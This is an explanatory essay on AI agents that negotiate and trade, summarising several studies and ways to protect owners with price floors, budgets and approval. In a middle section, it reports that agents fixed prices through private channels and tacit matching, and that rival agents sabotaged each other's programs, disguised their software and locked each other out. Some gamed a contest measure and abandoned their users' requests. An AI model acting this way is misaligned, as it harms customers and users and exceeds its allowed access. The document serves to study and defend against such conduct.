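In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over second-hand and retail goods for up to ten rounds. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. Agents made binding offers through a separate command and used messages only to persuade, so software could determine exactly what they had agreed. Each model played both roles against all five, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In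 400 of these a deal could benefit both sides, and in the other 200 the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal.

The first two columns of results show the share of the gap between the two secret prices that each model won when it made a deal. The last column shows how often it sold below its own minimum in the 200 cases where it should have walked away.

| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Sold below its minimum |
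|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then lowered its price enough to close 95.6% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It won the smallest share of the gain and closed the fewest deals, 86.4%. Its worst result was against o3, where it got 11.6% of the gain.

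Prices depended on the buyer. o3 took 88.4% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. Any seller that starts high and comes down until the buyer accepts will get more from a buyer who gives in early, so this difference doesn't show that o3 had worked out each buyer's strategy.

For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, every failure counted in the last column came against the same buyer, o3. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 23 of its 200 negotiations of this kind with o3 (11.5%), and its average of 2.3% over all five buyers also amounts to 23 failures, out of 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 19 failures, again all against o3. Testing either seller against only the other four buyers would have produced 800 of these negotiations and no failures. Under the instructions, every model had to treat its limit as mandatory and check its payoff before each decision.

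Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five models in December 2026. The release named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The release almost certainly describes this study, which has the same numbers and mostly Yale authors. If so, the December news concerns models from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

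### Better agents and better instructions

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without further human input. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Items that Opus sold in one of these runs and Haiku sold in the other fetched $3.64 more on average with Opus. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

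The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. An owner can only tell that an agent is losing by comparing its deals with what a better agent would have got for the same goods.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers whose agents were told to do so got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. In *Project Swap*, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

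Instructions may matter more when people work hard on them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warm agents did surprisingly well, and ruthless agents didn't do best, though many entrants had expected them to. This probably doesn't conflict with Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor results, since an agent can be friendly in tone and still refuse to lower its price.

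These agents vary widely in skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports large differences between models in consumer deals, while *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports agents that outperform trained business students. Average results and wins over people are weak evidence of how much the most skilful counterpart could extract from an agent, as the 23 failures against o3 show.

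### Taking the first offer

Buying something involves more than bargaining with one seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants act for customers and service agents act for businesses. A customer might want a restaurant with empanadas and free parking. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays. At first it doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

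The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got sharply worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

A business can exploit this habit of taking the first proposal by answering before its competitors, without needing an opponent model, lying or breaking a rule. The assistant also learns nothing about what the other businesses would have offered. The simplest defence is to keep the payment command locked until several proposals have arrived or a set time has passed. The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better, but the lock would work with any model.

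### Competing agents in August 2026

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests on newer models, up to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. All the agents were versions of Claude, and groups often consisted of copies of one model, so the agents were less like strangers than agents from different companies would be.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller and competition pushes prices down to cost. In runs where the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. They had worked out how the others would respond and adapted to it, at their customers' expense. The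 agents' owners could profit from this but could also be liable for price-fixing.

Agents did less well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Copies of one model tend to act alike even when nobody asks them to. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. An agent can predict a counterpart more easily if it knows which model the counterpart runs on, but a trick that works on one agent will probably also work on thousands of others running the same model.

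A third test measured how well a model detects a liar. The model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict the others. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In a negotiation, the agent may have no source but the counterpart, and so no other reports to compare.

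The worst results came when three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, though they were only following different instructions. The agents wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, disguised their own software as a rival's and locked each other out of the computer. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked out the rest.

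The agents that reached a truce first had to realise that their opponents were colleagues with other instructions, not saboteurs. More capable models did not always realise this sooner, and they were quicker to use force effectively. Even a peaceful ending could be bad for a user. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others lost, accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

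### Adding an opponent model to a language model

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that telling language-model agents what the other side wanted didn't reliably get them better deals in negotiations over several terms at once, even though the agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning.

Suppose a buyer learns that early payment, which would cost the buyer 5, is worth 20 to the seller. The buyer should offer it in return for a price cut of, say, 15, which leaves the buyer 10 and the seller 5 better off. Offering it for nothing leaves the buyer 5 worse off. The models often made the second kind of offer, responding to what the counterpart valued without securing enough of what they valued themselves. The informed side often got less for its concessions, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

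The experimenters then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The pursuers in Kalanther and colleagues' grid game had a similar difficulty, since knowing an evader's type wasn't enough to work out how to respond from their position.

Other methods change how the model learns. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the gain, but they closed fewer deals. They then practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward based on the result. They closed more deals, but their share of the gain fell partway back. The reward didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance,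 so the models learned to close deals. Practising against a single opponent also risks fitting the models to that opponent's habits, although the first stage made their results more even across cheap and expensive items, and this benefit carried over to new opponents.

Bergemann and colleagues also list methods that leave the model unchanged. Some add examples from successful practice negotiations to the prompt, which has improved prices. Others add feedback on how much each outcome is worth, which helps a model anticipate the other side. They think the model's ability to reason strategically limits how much these methods can help.

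### A floor that no message can move

The shop that sold tungsten cubes at a loss needed a program, separate from the model, that refuses to register a sale below a set price. Suppose an agent is selling a used laptop that a dealer will buy for $60 at any time. If the agent sells it at price $p$, the owner gains $p-60$ compared with going to the dealer, and otherwise gains 0. The program rejects any price below $60, and the model has no command to change that limit.

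The owner's gain can then never be negative, whatever the buyer writes and however the model replies. No seller can guarantee more than 0, because a buyer can always walk away, so the floor achieves the agent's security level. Unlike the kicker's 6/7, this guarantee holds in every sale.

Here is what could happen with a buyer who would pay up to $100:

| What the buyer does | What the model agrees to | Owner's gain without the floor | Owner's gain with the floor |
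|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the owner has approved $20 | $20 | −40 | 0 |
| Haggles normally | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Invents a cheaper offer elsewhere | $60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays $60 but asks for delivery and a warranty | $60, with extras that cost $25 | −25 | −25 |

In the third row, the buyer's lie costs the owner up to $40 that a better negotiator might have won, and the floor doesn't prevent that loss. A model that knows the floor may also reveal it. Hiding the floor from the model helps, but if the model agrees to everything, a buyer can still find it by raising its offer a dollar at a time until the program accepts.

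The case in the last row breaks the guarantee because the program checks only the price. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the command for making an offer has a separate field for side offers, and a real seller could promise delivery in an ordinary message. The program has to subtract the cost of every promise from the price, and the contract has to make clear that promises made outside the offer form aren't binding. The program must also check that the money has arrived. If the dealer's price rises to $90 during the day, a floor of $60 is too low.

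The owner can limit the damage from persuasion by raising the floor price. Suppose buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between $40 and $120, and every buyer talks the model down to the floor. With a floor of $60, the owner's break-even price, the owner gains nothing. With a floor of $90, 37.5% of buyers still buy, each for a gain of $30, so the owner gains an average of $11.25 per buyer. The owner would earn the same with a $60 floor and a model that closed every possible deal and won half the gain from each. A fixed price can therefore do as well as a fairly good negotiator, but it turns away buyers whose maximum is between $60 and $90.

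### Choosing the price outside the model

A program can also choose every offer and leave only the wording to the language model. Bergemann and colleagues describe a 2018 system for haggling over classified advertisements in which one part chose the action and another wrote the sentence. They also describe the program that Meta's researchers built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. It combined a language model with a planner that proposed moves, and it played at a human level.

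For the laptop, the program might open at $120 and come down by $5 each time the buyer raises its offer by at least $5, but never below $80. If it reads only the amounts of the buyer's binding offers, a story about a sick relative or a cheaper rival can't change its next price. A buyer can still mislead it with low offers, as in any other game, so the methods for limiting exploitability apply here too. The protection is weaker if the program relies on the language model's estimate of what the buyer would pay, because messages can influence that estimate.

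*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) shows that a program that enforces limits on a model's offers must also handle models that fail to answer. In its simulated market, nine small and medium-sized language models bargained alongside rule-based and trained negotiators. The models knew their exact price limits, but a program enforced the same rules on legal offers for every kind of negotiator. A model that failed to answer within 90 seconds, even after two retries, forfeited that day's negotiation, and a price floor that prevents bad sales can't prevent sales missed this way.

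### Limits on what the agent may do

A limit on each transaction does not limit the total loss. An agent that may spend $50 per purchase can lose $1,000 in 20 purchases, just as a poker agent with a risk budget for each hand can lose many times that budget over a match. The owner therefore also needs a total budget and a rule that stops the agent when that budget runs out.

Some of the agents that fought over the programming language had full administrator rights and used them to remove the others' access. A designer can withhold such rights or require a person to approve each use of them. No person approved anything in *Project Deal*, and Anthropic says agents shouldn't work this way in the real world. Approval works best for a few large decisions, because someone who has to approve hundreds of small ones will probably stop reading them.

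Counterparties also want to know that an agent has the authority it claims. Bansal and colleagues mention a payment system that Google developed with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, in which agents carry cryptographically signed "mandates". A signature can show that the owner authorised a purchase within certain limits, but not that the purchase was worth the money.

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that two agents with fair and properly enforced rules can still fail to trade. Suppose a product costs the seller $60, and both agents must split the gain equally. The seller's agent estimates that the product is worth $120 to the buyer and asks for $90. The buyer's agent estimates that it is worth $100 and will pay at most $80. If the buyer's agent is right, the two sides miss out on a total gain of $40. Certifying that each agent followed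 its rule wouldn't help, because they disagree about the product's value to the buyer. Evidence of that value might help, but the buyer may not want to provide it because the seller could also use it to charge more.
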